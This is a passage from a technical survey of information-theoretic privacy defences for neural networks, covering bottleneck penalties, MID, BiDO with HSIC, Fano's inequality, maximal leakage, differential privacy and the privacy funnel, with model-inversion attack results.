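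All three caveats still hold approximately when labels are slightly noisy. If the relationship between X and Y is within ε of deterministic, then for every weight the best models lie within a distance of order ε·log(1/ε) of the corner where the two straight pieces meet.

#### The test on handwritten digits

Kolchinsky and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Their network passed each image through a layer of two units with added Gaussian noise. For each weight on the penalty, they trained the network 20 times and kept the run with the best score.

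Sweeping λ produced only three kinds of model. At λ = 0, the layer held about 8 nats (11.5 bits) of information about the image and all the information about the digit. For λ between 0 and about 0.45, leakage dropped to about 2.3 nats (3.3 bits), the entropy of ten equally common digits. At λ ≈ 0.45, the network collapsed, so its activity no longer depended on the image.

In theory, the collapse happens at λ = 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the gap between theory and practice to problems such as errors in estimating the leakage and the difficulty of the optimisation. An owner therefore can't rely on the theoretical threshold to keep a real network from collapsing.

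Wang and colleagues got gradual trade-off curves by sweeping λ on face-recognition networks. Since the exact objective has no intermediate optimum for such data, the gradual response probably comes from their looser bound and imperfect training, so it is hard to predict what a given λ will do without trying it.

#### The squared penalty

The remedy is to square the leakage term and maximise

I(Y;Z) − λ·I(X;Z)²

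Under the ordinary penalty, each extra bit of leakage adds the same amount to the penalty. If each bit also adds the same utility, the owner should allow all of the leakage or none. The squared penalty grows at a rate of 2λr per bit when the model leaks r bits. The best point is where this rate equals the slope of the curve, F′(r) = 2λr. Because 2λr increases with r and the slope never does, this happens at no more than one point for a given λ, even if the curve is a straight line.

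For the photographs, where F(r) = r up to 1 bit, the squared penalty gives r = 1/(2λ). A weight of 1 therefore gives half a bit of leakage, and a weight of 2 gives a quarter of a bit. Below λ = 0.5, the name remains the best release. A weight of λ on the squared penalty acts like a weight of 2λ·I(X;Z) on the ordinary penalty, so the two weights aren't comparable without knowing the model's final leakage.

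On MNIST, raising the weight λ on the squared penalty reduced the number of clusters into which the network sorted images, from ten at λ = 0.05 (one per digit) to six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.0. The clusters had no obvious meaning. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own and the other eight shared the third, and different runs at the same weight grouped the digits differently. An owner can therefore use the squared penalty to choose how much a model leaks, but has no control over which information that is.

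*The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) proves that any strictly convex function of the leakage, meaning one whose slope keeps increasing, can explore the curve, not just the square. It also gives a formula for converting the weights.

### Points that no weight can reach

The theoretical curve assumes that the owner can build any release, with any form of randomisation. A network of a given design can produce only some of these releases, so its trade-off curve may have dents. Optimising a weighted sum skips the points in a dent because, for any weight, a point on one side of the dent scores at least as well.

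Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give a small example in *Position*. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. The right answer is the x at which sin x equals the limit. The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x. For every c below 1, its solution is x = π/2, which breaks the limit. For every c above 1, its solution is x = 0, which gives up more of the objective than the limit requires. Here too, changing the weight c only switches the solution between two extremes, although the problem doesn't involve labels or information.

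Their broader objections to fixed weights concern computation and accountability. Someone who wants a particular level of leakage has to guess a weight, train a model, measure the leakage and guess again. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, which required a network to use only half its parameters, this search took seven full training runs. Because a fixed weight doesn't specify a target, lowering it to gain a little accuracy looks like routine tuning, even though it relaxes the requirement.

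They recommend stating the cap and letting the weight adjust during training. Applied to leakage with a cap of r bits, the simplest rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(leakage − r))

where η is a small step size. The weight rises while the model leaks too much and falls when it has room to spare. In a classification test with a required average prediction, this method hit the target for step sizes spanning orders of magnitude, while no fixed weight on the same grid did. It also solved the cos x example, though only with a more elaborate update rule that damps oscillations.

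These tests did not involve privacy, but the approach fits a penalty like MID's fairly well. MID computes an upper bound on I(X;Z), so keeping that bound under the cap also keeps the true leakage under it, at least on the training data. Ramirez and colleagues warn that a constraint met on the training data may fail on new data.

### How owners choose weights in practice

Published defences mostly use fixed weights. A sweep of λ like the one by Wang and colleagues shows the whole range but takes many training runs. Later comparisons often take a single value from earlier work. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* sets MID's weight to 0.01 for this reason, and reports how two sizes of network then fared against a standard white-box attack:

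| Network and data | Test accuracy, undefended → MID | Attack accuracy, undefended → MID |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 95.8% → 95.0% | 88.2% → 39.1% |
| ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 95.0% → 92.4% | 90.1% → 71.4% |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | 83.8% → 80.2% | 49.7% → 47.4% |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 85.9% → 73.7% | 63.4% → 38.6% |

The same weight, 0.01, cut attack accuracy by more than half in one setting and barely changed it in another, so the weight alone is a poor guide to how well a model is protected. Some of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was ten times lower than usual for the MID networks on FaceScrub because this gave a stronger defence at similar accuracy.

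#### Matching accuracy

For the ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, attack accuracy fell by 25 points, but test accuracy fell by 12, and lower test accuracy by itself tends to make a network harder to attack. Defences therefore need to be compared at equal test accuracy. The same paper measures the effect of lower test accuracy by stopping the training of an undefended ResNet-152 early. Test accuracy on FaceScrub dropped from 96% to 92%, and attack accuracy dropped from 88% to 63%.

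This early-stopped network is a fairer baseline for any defence whose test accuracy also ends up near 92%. TL-DMI, a defence that limits how many of the network's parameters train on the private data, still did much better, with 91% test accuracy and 16% attack accuracy.

#### Tuning to a measured dependence

Raising the weight until some measure of dependence is low, without running an attack, may not protect the training data. Bilateral Dependency Optimization (BiDO), Peng and colleagues' method, penalises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based measure of dependence used in place of mutual information. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* reports results for BiDO retrained with a different weight on this term. The HSIC between the input and the first of the network's four main blocks fell from 74 to 2, but attack accuracy rose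 from 78.0% to 81.5%.

This is a reason not to tune to the measure alone, but it isn't a clean test. The retrained network was also slightly more accurate (94.0% against 92.8%), and HSIC hardly changed in the last block, the one closest to the output.

#### Tuning to a known attack

The remaining option is to raise λ until a particular attack mostly fails. But an attack's success is only a lower bound on what the model leaks, since an attack can fail either because the information is gone or because the attacker's search got stuck.

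Smith and colleagues tested which it was by keeping the trained networks fixed and changing the attack. They replaced the standard attack's loss function with one of two versions of cross-entropy and made its small initial step size ten times larger. One version keeps pushing towards the target identity when the model is nearly certain of it, where the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy fades. An attack whose settings are changed to suit the defence is called an adaptive attack.

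On FaceScrub, attack accuracy rose from 39.1% to 59.0% against the MID-trained ResNet-152 and from 75.4% to 87.6% against BiDO. An owner who stopped raising λ once the standard attack's accuracy fell below 40% would have stopped too early.

The results on CelebA were worse for MID. The stronger attacks raised attack accuracy from 45.9% to 69.5% for the undefended network and from 47.4% to 78.1% for the MID network. The MID network was easier to attack even though its test accuracy was about four points lower, so on this dataset MID reduced accuracy without providing any protection.

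Smith and colleagues did not retrain the networks with larger weights, so their results don't show whether a higher λ would have stopped the stronger attacks, or how much it would have reduced accuracy. To find out, an owner would have to repeat the sweep against the new attack, training at least one network for each value of λ.

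## What a low mutual information does and does not guarantee

A limit on mutual information covers every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, because an attacker cannot use information that the release doesn't contain. An owner who sees one attack fail learns only about that attack. Fano's inequality turns the limit into a minimum failure rate for attackers.

### Fano's inequality

Suppose a release concerns one of 1,024 equally likely people and carries 2 bits of information about which one. An attacker trying to name the person starts with log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty and has 8 bits left, on average, after seeing the release.

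Someone could settle those 8 bits in two steps. The first is to ask whether the attacker's guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. If the guess is wrong, the second is to ask which of the other 1,023 people it is, which takes at most 10 bits. The two steps must cover the remaining uncertainty, so

8 ≤ 1 + 10·P(wrong)

and the attacker guesses wrong at least 70% of the time. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the general form for M equally likely possibilities, which in bits is

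P(wrong) ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ M

where I is the mutual information between the release and the secret. The bound holds for any strategy and any amount of computing power.

The 1 in this formula is a simplification, since a yes-or-no answer carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) keeps the exact term and solves for the error rate numerically. For 1,024 people and 2 bits, this raises the minimum error rate to 71.4%.

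The attacker can then succeed up to 28.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess, so two bits is not a small leak for a secret of this size. A secret with more possible values can leak more bits at the same failure rate. If the secret is a ten-digit number, which has ten billion possible values, a release can leak about 9 bits and the attacker will still be wrong at least 70% of the time.

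Fano's simple form is useless for a yes-or-no secret, because the right-hand side is never positive when M = 2. Membership inference is a secret of this kind. Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, use a version that covers it. If p is the attacker's best success rate without the release and q is the success rate with it, then

q·log(q/p) + (1−q)·log((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ I

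The left-hand side is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability q and one with probability p. When p is 50%, a release carrying 0.25 nats (0.36 bits) allows a success rate of up to 83.8%, and one carrying about 0.001 nats allows up to 52.2%.

The guarantee also covers secrets that an attacker only needs to estimate approximately. *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues, 2014) proves that mutual information limits how much a release can improve any inference whose loss is bounded, such as estimating a person's age when the error can't exceed 100 years.

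### Repeated queries

These limits apply to everything the attacker sees, and a released model can answer many queries. If each of the 1,024 people has a ten-digit binary number, an answer that reveals two of the digits carries only 2 bits. But if each answer reveals two new digits, the first leaves 256 candidates, the next three leave 64, 16 and 4, and the fifth identifies the person.

The chain rule gives the total for T answers R₁ to R_T about a secret S:

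I(S; R₁,…,R_T) = Σₜ I(S; Rₜ | R₁,…,Rₜ₋₁)

Each term is conditional on the earlier answers, so it can be much larger than the information the answer would reveal by itself. Suppose the attacker asks "Is it person 17?" The answer gives about 0.011 bits to someone who knows nothing else, because it is almost certainly no. If earlier answers have already narrowed the possibilities to persons 17 and 18, it gives a full bit. So if the owner adds just enough noise to keep each answer, on its own, within a small limit, an attacker who chooses questions based on earlier answers can still learn far more than the sum of those limits.

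Zhu and colleagues solve this by having the owner track what the attacker could have worked out so far and use that to set the noise for each new answer. They prove that the total then grows only in proportion to the number of queries. Earlier methods for this setting either gave totals that grew with the square of the number of queries or used noise that ignored how stable the model's predictions were.

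In a test of the method on CIFAR-10, the secret was which images from a pool were in the training set, and each image had a 50% chance of being included. With mutual information limited to 2⁻³² nats per query, accuracy was 87.79%. Over a million queries, that limit adds up to about 0.00023 nats, which means membership inference can succeed at most 51.08% of the time.

The budget still runs out eventually. To avoid this, the owner can answer a fixed number of queries about public images and train a new model on the answers. By the data-processing inequality, that model reveals no more about the original training set than the answers did, however often people query it. Zhu and colleagues did this with 210,000 answers on a subset of the ImageNet image collection. The new model was 91.86% accurate on CIFAR-10, with membership inference success limited to 50.49%.

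### An average can hide rare disclosures

Mutual information is an average over people and over outputs, so releases with the same number of bits can be very different to attack. Each of these releases carries 2 bits about one of the 1,024 people:

| The release gives | Mutual information | Attacker's best success rate | Maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of four groups of 256 people | 2 bits | 0.4% | 2 bits |
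| the right name 20% of the time, otherwise a blank | 2 bits | 20.1% | 7.7 bits |
| the right name 28.6% of the time, otherwise a random wrong name | 2 bits | 28.6% | 8.2 bits |

The last row reaches Fano's limit exactly, so the inequality can't be improved without knowing more about the release.

Maximal leakage, in the last column, comes from Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. They take an attacker who wants to guess some quantity U that depends on the secret X, and compare the chance of guessing it with and without the release. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest possible ratio between the two chances, over every choice of U. If it is ℓ bits, then no guess about anything connected to the secret becomes more than 2^ℓ times as likely to succeed. The definition ranges over infinitely many quantities, but it reduces to a short formula:

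maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_y maxₓ P(y|x)

For each possible output y, the formula takes the input that makes y most likely and adds up those probabilities.

A release that reveals a random 128-bit key 1% of the time and is otherwise blank has a mutual information with the key of 0.01 × 128 = 1.28 bits. In the formula for maximal leakage, each of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys contributes 0.01 and the blank contributes 0.99, so the maximal leakage is log₂(0.01 × 2¹²⁸ + 0.99), or about 121 bits. Fano's inequality correctly gives a failure rate of at least 98%, since the attacker fails 99% of the time. But a 1% chance of losing an otherwise unguessable key would be disastrous for most owners, and they could not see that risk from the mutual information alone.

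The release with the lower mutual information can be the worse one for privacy. Xiao and Khisti (2019), in *Maximal Information Leakage based Privacy Preserving Data Disclosure Mechanisms*, compare two ways of releasing a random 128-bit number. The first gives the entire number if it is even and a constant if it is odd. The second always gives the last 65 bits. The mutual information between the number and the release is 64.5 bits for the first and 65 for the second, so a mutual-information penalty would favour the first. But an attacker can guess the entire number half the time from the first, and with probability 2⁻⁶³ from the second. Maximal leakage ranks the two correctly, at about 127 bits for the first and 65 for the second.

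Xiao and Khisti also trained networks to disguise data while penalising an approximation of maximal leakage. On two image datasets, their method protected privacy at least as well as earlier methods based on mutual information.

Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and that the ratio between them has no upper limit, so no fixed multiple of mutual information is an upper bound on maximal leakage. If a fair bit is flipped with probability 0.49 before release, the maximal leakage is 0.029 bits, about 100 times the mutual information between the original and released bits. With a flip probability of 0.499, the ratio is about 1,000.

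#### Differential privacy as a worst-case limit

Maximal leakage still averages over outputs, so a disclosure that is rare enough barely affects it. If the release revealed the 128-bit key with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, its maximal leakage would be about 1 bit. Differential privacy is stricter. In the form that Zhong and Bu (2022), in *Privacy-Utility Trade-Off*, set out, a randomised procedure Q is ε-differentially private if

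Q(y|x) ≤ e^ε · Q(y|x′)

for every output y and every pair of neighbouring inputs x and x′. Neighbouring inputs are usually databases that differ in one person's record. No output, however unlikely, can be much more probable with one person's record than with another in its place.

If any two keys count as neighbours, the release that sometimes reveals the key fails differential privacy for every ε, because the output "the key is x" has probability 0.01 when the key is x and zero otherwise. A common relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, so it would permit this release at δ = 0.01. Owners therefore need a very small δ, and Zhu and colleagues use 10⁻⁵ in their comparisons.

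The question "Is it person 17?" illustrates the other kind of averaging. A release that always answers it correctly has a mutual information of 0.011 bits and a maximal leakage of 1 bit, but it exposes person 17 every time and is not differentially private.

Differential privacy is a stricter guarantee than a limit on mutual information, and it can require much more noise. According to *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025), the noise needed for differential privacy grows with the square root of the number of values released, whereas a limit on mutual information often needs a fixed amount. The usual way of setting noise for a mutual-information limit still adds more than necessary when the noisy output isn't Gaussian, because it relies on an upper bound that is exact only for Gaussian outputs.

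### Deterministic networks

Both kinds of limit depend on the mutual information being meaningful. In a deterministic network it often isn't, because I(X;Z) is typically infinite or constant regardless of the weights.

For example, suppose X is a number between 0 and 1 with unlimited decimal places, and a layer has a single activation, Z = X/100. Z contains every digit of X, shifted two places to the right, so it carries infinitely many bits about X. Computers round numbers, so the information is finite in practice, but a layer with thousands of activations can still hold more than enough to distinguish every image.

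Researchers have nonetheless published curves in which I(X;Z) falls as a deterministic network trains, by sorting activations into bins and measuring the information in the bin numbers. Suppose four equally likely images have activations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the bins are 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. The bin number carries 1 bit of information about the image. If further training divides every activation by 100, all four land in the first bin and the estimate falls to zero. The true figure is 2 bits before and after, because the activations still identify the image, and an attacker with white-box access can recover the original values by multiplying by 100.

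Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain the published curves by noting that the binned estimate measures how tightly the network clusters images that share a label, which is a real property of the network but differs from I(X;Z). An owner who reports a low I(X;Z) for a deterministic network is therefore reporting a property of the estimator. MID avoids this problem by adding noise to Z. The top label also avoids it because it can carry at most log₂ of the number of classes, in bits.

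### Scrambled outputs

Dividing by 100 is one example of an invertible change, meaning one that someone can undo exactly. No invertible change affects mutual information. If g is invertible, the data-processing inequality applies in both directions:

I(X; g(Z)) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ I(X; g(Z))

The left-hand inequality holds because g(Z) is computed from Z, and the right-hand one holds because Z can be recovered from g(Z). The two quantities are therefore equal.

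Suppose the model that releases the exact photograph of Alice or Bob first shuffles the pixels, always in the same order. The result looks like static, but it still carries 2 bits because each photograph produces a different pattern. The shuffling therefore doesn't reduce a mutual-information penalty. In this case it shouldn't, because anyone who can submit photographs and see the results can learn which pattern belongs to which photograph.

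The same property can make the measure overstate what an attacker can learn. If the model encrypted each photograph with a strong cipher and a fixed secret key, the mutual information calculated for that fixed map would again be 2 bits. But in a large collection of photographs, an attacker without the key might learn almost nothing in practice.

A mutual-information penalty applied during training also does not account for how the network arranges its activations, which affects an inversion attack that searches by gradient descent. Suppose that a single activation is 1 or 2 for Alice's photographs and 3 or 4 for Bob's, while in another network it is 1 or 3 for Alice's and 2 or 4 for Bob's. Both activations carry 2 bits about the photograph and 1 bit about the name, but a single threshold separates the two people only in the first network. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory*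 (Alomrani, 2021) describes similar artificial examples, in which two networks hold the same information but one is clearly more robust to noise.

### The input behind an output and the training data

I(X;Ŷ) measures how much one output reveals about the input that produced it. This is what matters if a hospital sends a patient's scan to a model and an outsider intercepts the answer. But an attacker on a released model usually supplies the inputs and wants to learn about the training data, so even an exact value of I(X;Ŷ) may describe the wrong relationship.

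Information about the training data reaches the attacker by a different route:

training set → weights → anything the attacker computes

By the data-processing inequality, the mutual information between the training set and the weights limits what this attacker can learn, and it can be large even when I(X;Ŷ) is small. For example, a model that answers every query with the same phone number, copied from its training data, has I(X;Ŷ) = 0 because its output doesn't depend on the input, yet the first query reveals the number. Conversely, a hand-written program that returns its input unchanged has the largest possible I(X;Ŷ) but reveals nothing about training data because it has none.

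A limit on the mutual information between a release and its training data can limit how often an attacker identifies a training record. *PAC Privacy* (2022) gives an example in which each record is one of 100 equally likely values and the release carries 1 nat about the whole training set. An attacker can then identify a given record at most 36% of the time. If the procedure treats all records alike, the 1 nat is spread across them, and the limit falls to 17% with 10 records and 6% with 50.

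Guo and colleagues tested a limit of this kind on GPT-2. They trained it further on a sentence that gave John Smith's credit card number as one token drawn at random from 50,256, and made the training differentially private by adding noise. The attacker compared the model before and after this training and picked the token whose likelihood had risen most. They measured the attacker's success as advantage, which is the success rate rescaled so that blind guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 1. With a privacy budget of 6, Fano's inequality limited the advantage to about 0.5, and the simulated attacks achieved less than that.

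Wang and colleagues' aim lies between these two cases, since they want to protect the whole distribution of inputs that receive a given label. I(X;Ŷ) is relevant because it equals the average KL divergence between the distribution of inputs that produce each output and the distribution of all inputs. If it were zero, the photographs labelled "Alice" would have the same distribution as all the photographs. But if a model recognises Alice, the photographs it labels "Alice" must differ from the rest, which is a problem for Wang and colleagues' argument against differential privacy.

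### Why differential privacy seems to need a tiny budget

Wang and colleagues describe inversion as a game:

1. The owner draws n training records from the population and trains a model.
2. The owner draws a fresh person and gives the attacker the model, the person's label and any features that are not sensitive.
3. The attacker wins by naming the sensitive feature, or some property of it, such as hair colour.

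An attacker will sometimes win by luck, so they subtract the success rate in an imaginary population where the sensitive feature has the same overall frequencies but no connection to the label or to the other features. The difference is the attacker's advantage. (It isn't rescaled, unlike the advantage that Guo and colleagues measure.)

Their first theorem links this to a second game, in which the attacker sees a model and has to tell whether it learned from real records or from the imaginary, disconnected ones. If g is the best possible chance of winning the second game, then

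advantage ≤ 2g − 1

A coin toss wins the second game half the time, so if nobody can do better than that, the advantage is zero.

Their second theorem limits g for a differentially private training procedure. Replacing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A real training set and a disconnected one almost always differ in all n records, so the factor between them can be as large as e^(nε). With δ = 0, this gives g ≤ e^(nε)/(e^(nε) + 1), and the two theorems together give

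advantage ≤ (e^(nε) − 1)/(e^(nε) + 1)

For a training set of 10,000 records, the limits are:

| Privacy budget ε | nε | Limit on the attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 (no protection) |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The limit approaches zero only if ε shrinks faster than 1/n. Wang and colleagues conclude from this that differential privacy can't stop inversion at reasonable utility.

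#### The same test applied to any accurate model

The argument proves too much, as the definitions themselves show. In face recognition the whole photograph is sensitive, so the disconnected training set consists of photographs with the names shuffled. To win the second game, an attacker can take one photograph of a person whose name they know, run the model on it, and answer "real" if the model gets the name right. If the model's accuracy is a after training on real data and a₀ after training on shuffled names, the attacker wins with probability

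½·a + ½·(1 − a₀)

and 2g − 1 is therefore at least a − a₀. This is the model's accuracy above chance. How the owner trained the model makes no difference.

Wang and colleagues compared reconstructions from a MID network and a differentially private network, both about 81% accurate. With many people to choose from, a₀ is close to zero, so the first theorem can't limit the attacker's advantage to less than about 0.8 for either network. Yet the reconstructions looked very different, so this game doesn't measure whatever protected the MID network in that experiment.

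The requirement on ε effectively prevents learning. A procedure with δ = 0 can produce a model 80 percentage points more accurate than chance only if nε is at least 2.2. If nε is close to zero, the model is nearly the same whether the names are right or shuffled, so it can't have learned to recognise anyone.

There is an exception when only some features are sensitive. A warfarin model that uses age and weight but ignores the genetic marker would be just as accurate if it were trained on records with the markers shuffled, so it could pass. The game penalises accuracy that comes from the sensitive feature, and in face recognition all of the accuracy comes from that feature.

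The original inversion game has a different flaw. Wang and colleagues observe that the attacker's best strategy is to name the most probable value of the sensitive feature given everything else, and the success rate of this strategy depends only on the population. For the four photographs, an attacker who knows the collection and is given the name "Alice" picks the right photograph half the time. If names and photographs were unconnected, the attacker would be right a quarter of the time. The advantage is therefore 0.25 against every model, even one that returns a constant. The paper's appendix discusses two other baselines, under which the same attacker has an advantage of zero against every model, so the choice of λ doesn't affect the advantage under any of the three.

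The second theorem also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Wang and colleagues draw. They describe its bound as tight, which means that some differentially private procedure can reach it, but the procedures people actually use may not come close. The theorem shows that differential privacy gives no guarantee against this kind of inversion at useful budgets, but it doesn't show that every differentially private model is easy to invert.

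#### Protecting one person's record

For a single training record, much larger budgets can be enough. Guo and colleagues trained a linear regression on the warfarin data and added Gaussian noise to its weights. Their attacker had the noisy weights and knew every record in full, except for one patient's genetic marker, which has three possible values. At a privacy budget of about 2, the noise made the dose predictions only moderately worse, and Fano's inequality limited the attacker's advantage to about 0.1. Always guessing the most common marker is right 36.7% of the time, so the attacker could be right at most about 43% of the time.

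Guo and colleagues' result concerns what the model reveals about one patient because that patient's record was in the training set, which is what differential privacy addresses. Wang and colleagues' result concerns what it reveals about anyone in the population, including people who never contributed a record. If a dosing model has learned that people with a certain marker need less warfarin, a low dose is evidence of the marker for every patient, and protecting individual records cannot prevent that.

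### The privacy funnel

An owner who knows which fact needs hiding can penalise information about that fact alone. Makhdoumi and colleagues call this the privacy funnel. Let S be the sensitive attribute, X the data and Z the release, with Z computed only from X. The owner chooses Z to

minimise I(S;Z) subject to I(X;Z) ≥ r

for some required number of bits r. The information bottleneck pushes I(X;Z) down, whereas the funnel requires it to stay high and pushes down only the part that concerns S.

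Suppose Alice and Bob each have one photograph with glasses and one without, and the sensitive attribute is whether the person is wearing glasses:

| The release gives | I(X;Z) | I(S;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| the exact photograph | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| only the name | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| only whether there are glasses | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A penalty on I(X;Z) is the same for releasing the name as for releasing the glasses. With r = 1, the funnel's solution is to release the name, which reveals nothing about S. A release that reveals nothing about S can carry at most H(X|S) bits about the data, and here the name reaches that limit of 1 bit. *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (2026) calls a case "perfectly representable" when some release reaches the limit.

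Finding the best release is hard because the problem is not convex, so a search can get stuck in a local optimum. Makhdoumi and colleagues offer a greedy algorithm that is only locally optimal. Later versions of the method, such as *Deep Variational Privacy Funnel* (2024), use neural networks and apply it to face recognition. If the system reconstructs an image from Z and releases it, *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) recommends measuring privacy and utility on that image, since it is what the attacker sees.

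The funnel protects only the attributes the owner names, so a release designed to hide whether a person wears glasses can fully reveal the person's age. The broader penalty on I(X;Z) that Atashin and colleagues favour for unknown attributes avoids this, but it also removes information that nobody needed to hide.

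## Penalising what internal states carry about inputs

MID usually adds its noise near the output, so the earlier layers can still hold almost all the information in the photograph. Other defences directly penalise the information in those layers. Limiting the information in an early layer also limits it in the output, and helps against attackers with white-box access, who can read every layer.

In split deployment, also called collaborative inference, a phone or camera runs the first few layers of a network and sends the resulting internal states, or activations, to a server, which runs the rest. The input, such as a photograph, never leaves the device, but whoever controls the server can try to reconstruct it from the activations. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes the same risk in large language models. Operators may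 split these models across machines or monitor their internal states for signs of hallucination, and the paper's attacks recover users' prompts from those states.

### Bilateral dependency optimisation

BiDO, which Peng and colleagues published in 2022, adds two terms to the training loss for every hidden layer Zⱼ that it covers:

minimise E[ loss(Y, f(X)) ] + λ Σⱼ d(X,Zⱼ) − λ_Y Σⱼ d(Zⱼ,Y)

Here d measures dependence. The weight λ (λx in their notation) lowers the dependence between the input and each layer, and λ_Y raises the dependence between each layer and the label.

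Peng and colleagues added the label term because they thought that penalising input-output dependence alone works against the task loss. To show this, they trained a face-recognition model with such a penalty and no label term. Test accuracy was about 85% at a penalty weight of 5 and about 0.15% at a weight of 20.

If d were mutual information, the identity I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y) would show exactly what the label term does:

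λ·I(X;Z) − λ_Y·I(Z;Y) = λ·I(X;Z|Y) − (λ_Y − λ)·I(Z;Y)

When λ_Y is at least λ, the two terms together no longer penalise information about the label. But BiDO differs less from MID than Peng and colleagues suggest, because MID's objective for neural networks also rewards I(Z;Y), through the classification loss. BiDO differs mainly in rewarding dependence on the label at each layer separately, and in how it measures dependence.

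### Measuring dependence with kernels

Peng and colleagues replaced mutual information because computing it for high-dimensional data takes so much computation that MID had to approximate it. They also suspected that MID's changes to the last layer reduced accuracy. In one of their tests, a MID network with λ = 0 reached 52.5% test accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the undefended network.

Their main substitute, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), compares similarities between inputs with similarities between activations. If similar photographs tend to produce similar activations, the activations depend on the photographs. A kernel k(x,x′) scores the similarity of two inputs, and a second kernel l(z,z′) does the same for two activations. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart,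 at a rate set by the width σ.

If (X′,Z′) and (X″,Z″) are independent copies of (X,Z), then

HSIC(X,Z) = E[k(X,X′)·l(Z,Z′)] − 2E[k(X,X′)·l(Z,Z″)] + E[k(X,X′)]·E[l(Z,Z′)]

For a suitable ("universal") kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero exactly when X and Z are independent.

On a batch of N examples, the estimate is

HSIC ≈ Tr(KHLH) / (N−1)²

K and L are N × N tables of the similarity scores for every pair in the batch. H is the centring matrix, with 1 − 1/N on the diagonal and −1/N elsewhere. The computation takes three steps:

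1. Fill in K from the inputs and L from the activations.
2. Centre L by subtracting each row's average and each column's average from every entry, then adding back the overall average. This gives HLH.
3. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of HLH, add up the products and divide by (N−1)².

Suppose the batch is the four photographs of Alice and Bob, and each kernel gives 1 for identical items and 0 otherwise. If Z is the name, L has a 1 for every pair with the same name, and centring turns its entries into 0.5 and −0.5. K has a 1 only where a photograph is paired with itself, so the products of the entries of K and the centred L add up to 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the estimate is 2/9, or 0.22.

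| Z holds | HSIC(X,Z) | HSIC(Z,Y) | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the exact photograph | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| only the name | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| a constant | 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The photograph and the name have the same mutual information in the last column, but the name's HSIC score is twice the photograph's. BiDO's label term therefore favours layers that merge all the photographs of one person, even before the leakage penalty applies.

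The same column shows that HSIC doesn't satisfy the data-processing inequality. The name is computable from the photograph, yet it has a higher HSIC with the label than the photograph does. A low HSIC at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee a low HSIC at later layers or at the output.

HSIC also depends on the kernel's width. If the activations for the four photographs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the kernel for Z is Gaussian with σ = 1, HSIC(X,Z) is 0.22. Dividing every activation by 100 lowers it to less than 0.0001, though an attacker can undo the division. Scaling σ with the typical distance between activations prevents the drop in this case.

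HSIC takes little computation and works without noise. In a deterministic network, mutual information is usually infinite or constant, whereas HSIC stays finite and changes smoothly with the weights. For a batch of m examples, the computation grows with m² per layer. Peng and colleagues also tested constrained covariance (COCO), which is the largest covariance between any function of X and any function of Z within a limited class. Its computation grows with m³.

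### The 2022 results

Peng and colleagues tested BiDO on CelebA faces against the strongest white-box attacks of the time. GMI is the generator-based attack by Zhang and colleagues, and KED-MI improves on it by using the target model to train the generator. For each defence, the table gives the most accurate of three settings:

| Defence | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, GMI | Attack accuracy, KED-MI |
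|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.2% | 16.7% | 75.9% |
| MID | 78.7% | 15.7% | 69.6% |
| BiDO with COCO | 81.6% | 13.7% | 62.9% |
| BiDO with HSIC | 80.4% | 6.5% | 46.5% |

BiDO with HSIC was more accurate than MID and harder to attack. A third attack, VMI, had a success rate of 29% to 30% against the defended networks, compared with 37% against the undefended network, though the BiDO networks kept more of their accuracy. Newer attacks are much stronger, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to protection today.

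Peng and colleagues also removed the HSIC terms one at a time and repeated the KED-MI attack:

| Loss | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| task loss only | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| with the leakage penalty only | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| with the label term only | 64.7% | 27.5% |
| with both | 76.4% | 31.4% |

The leakage penalty alone made the model unusable, which supports adding a second term. But the label term alone more than halved attack accuracy without penalising dependence on the input. Some of that drop comes from the model's 20-point loss of accuracy, and some may come from the merging that HSIC rewards. The experiment doesn't show how much of BiDO's protection comes from lower dependence on the input.

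### The 2025 version: recognising strangers

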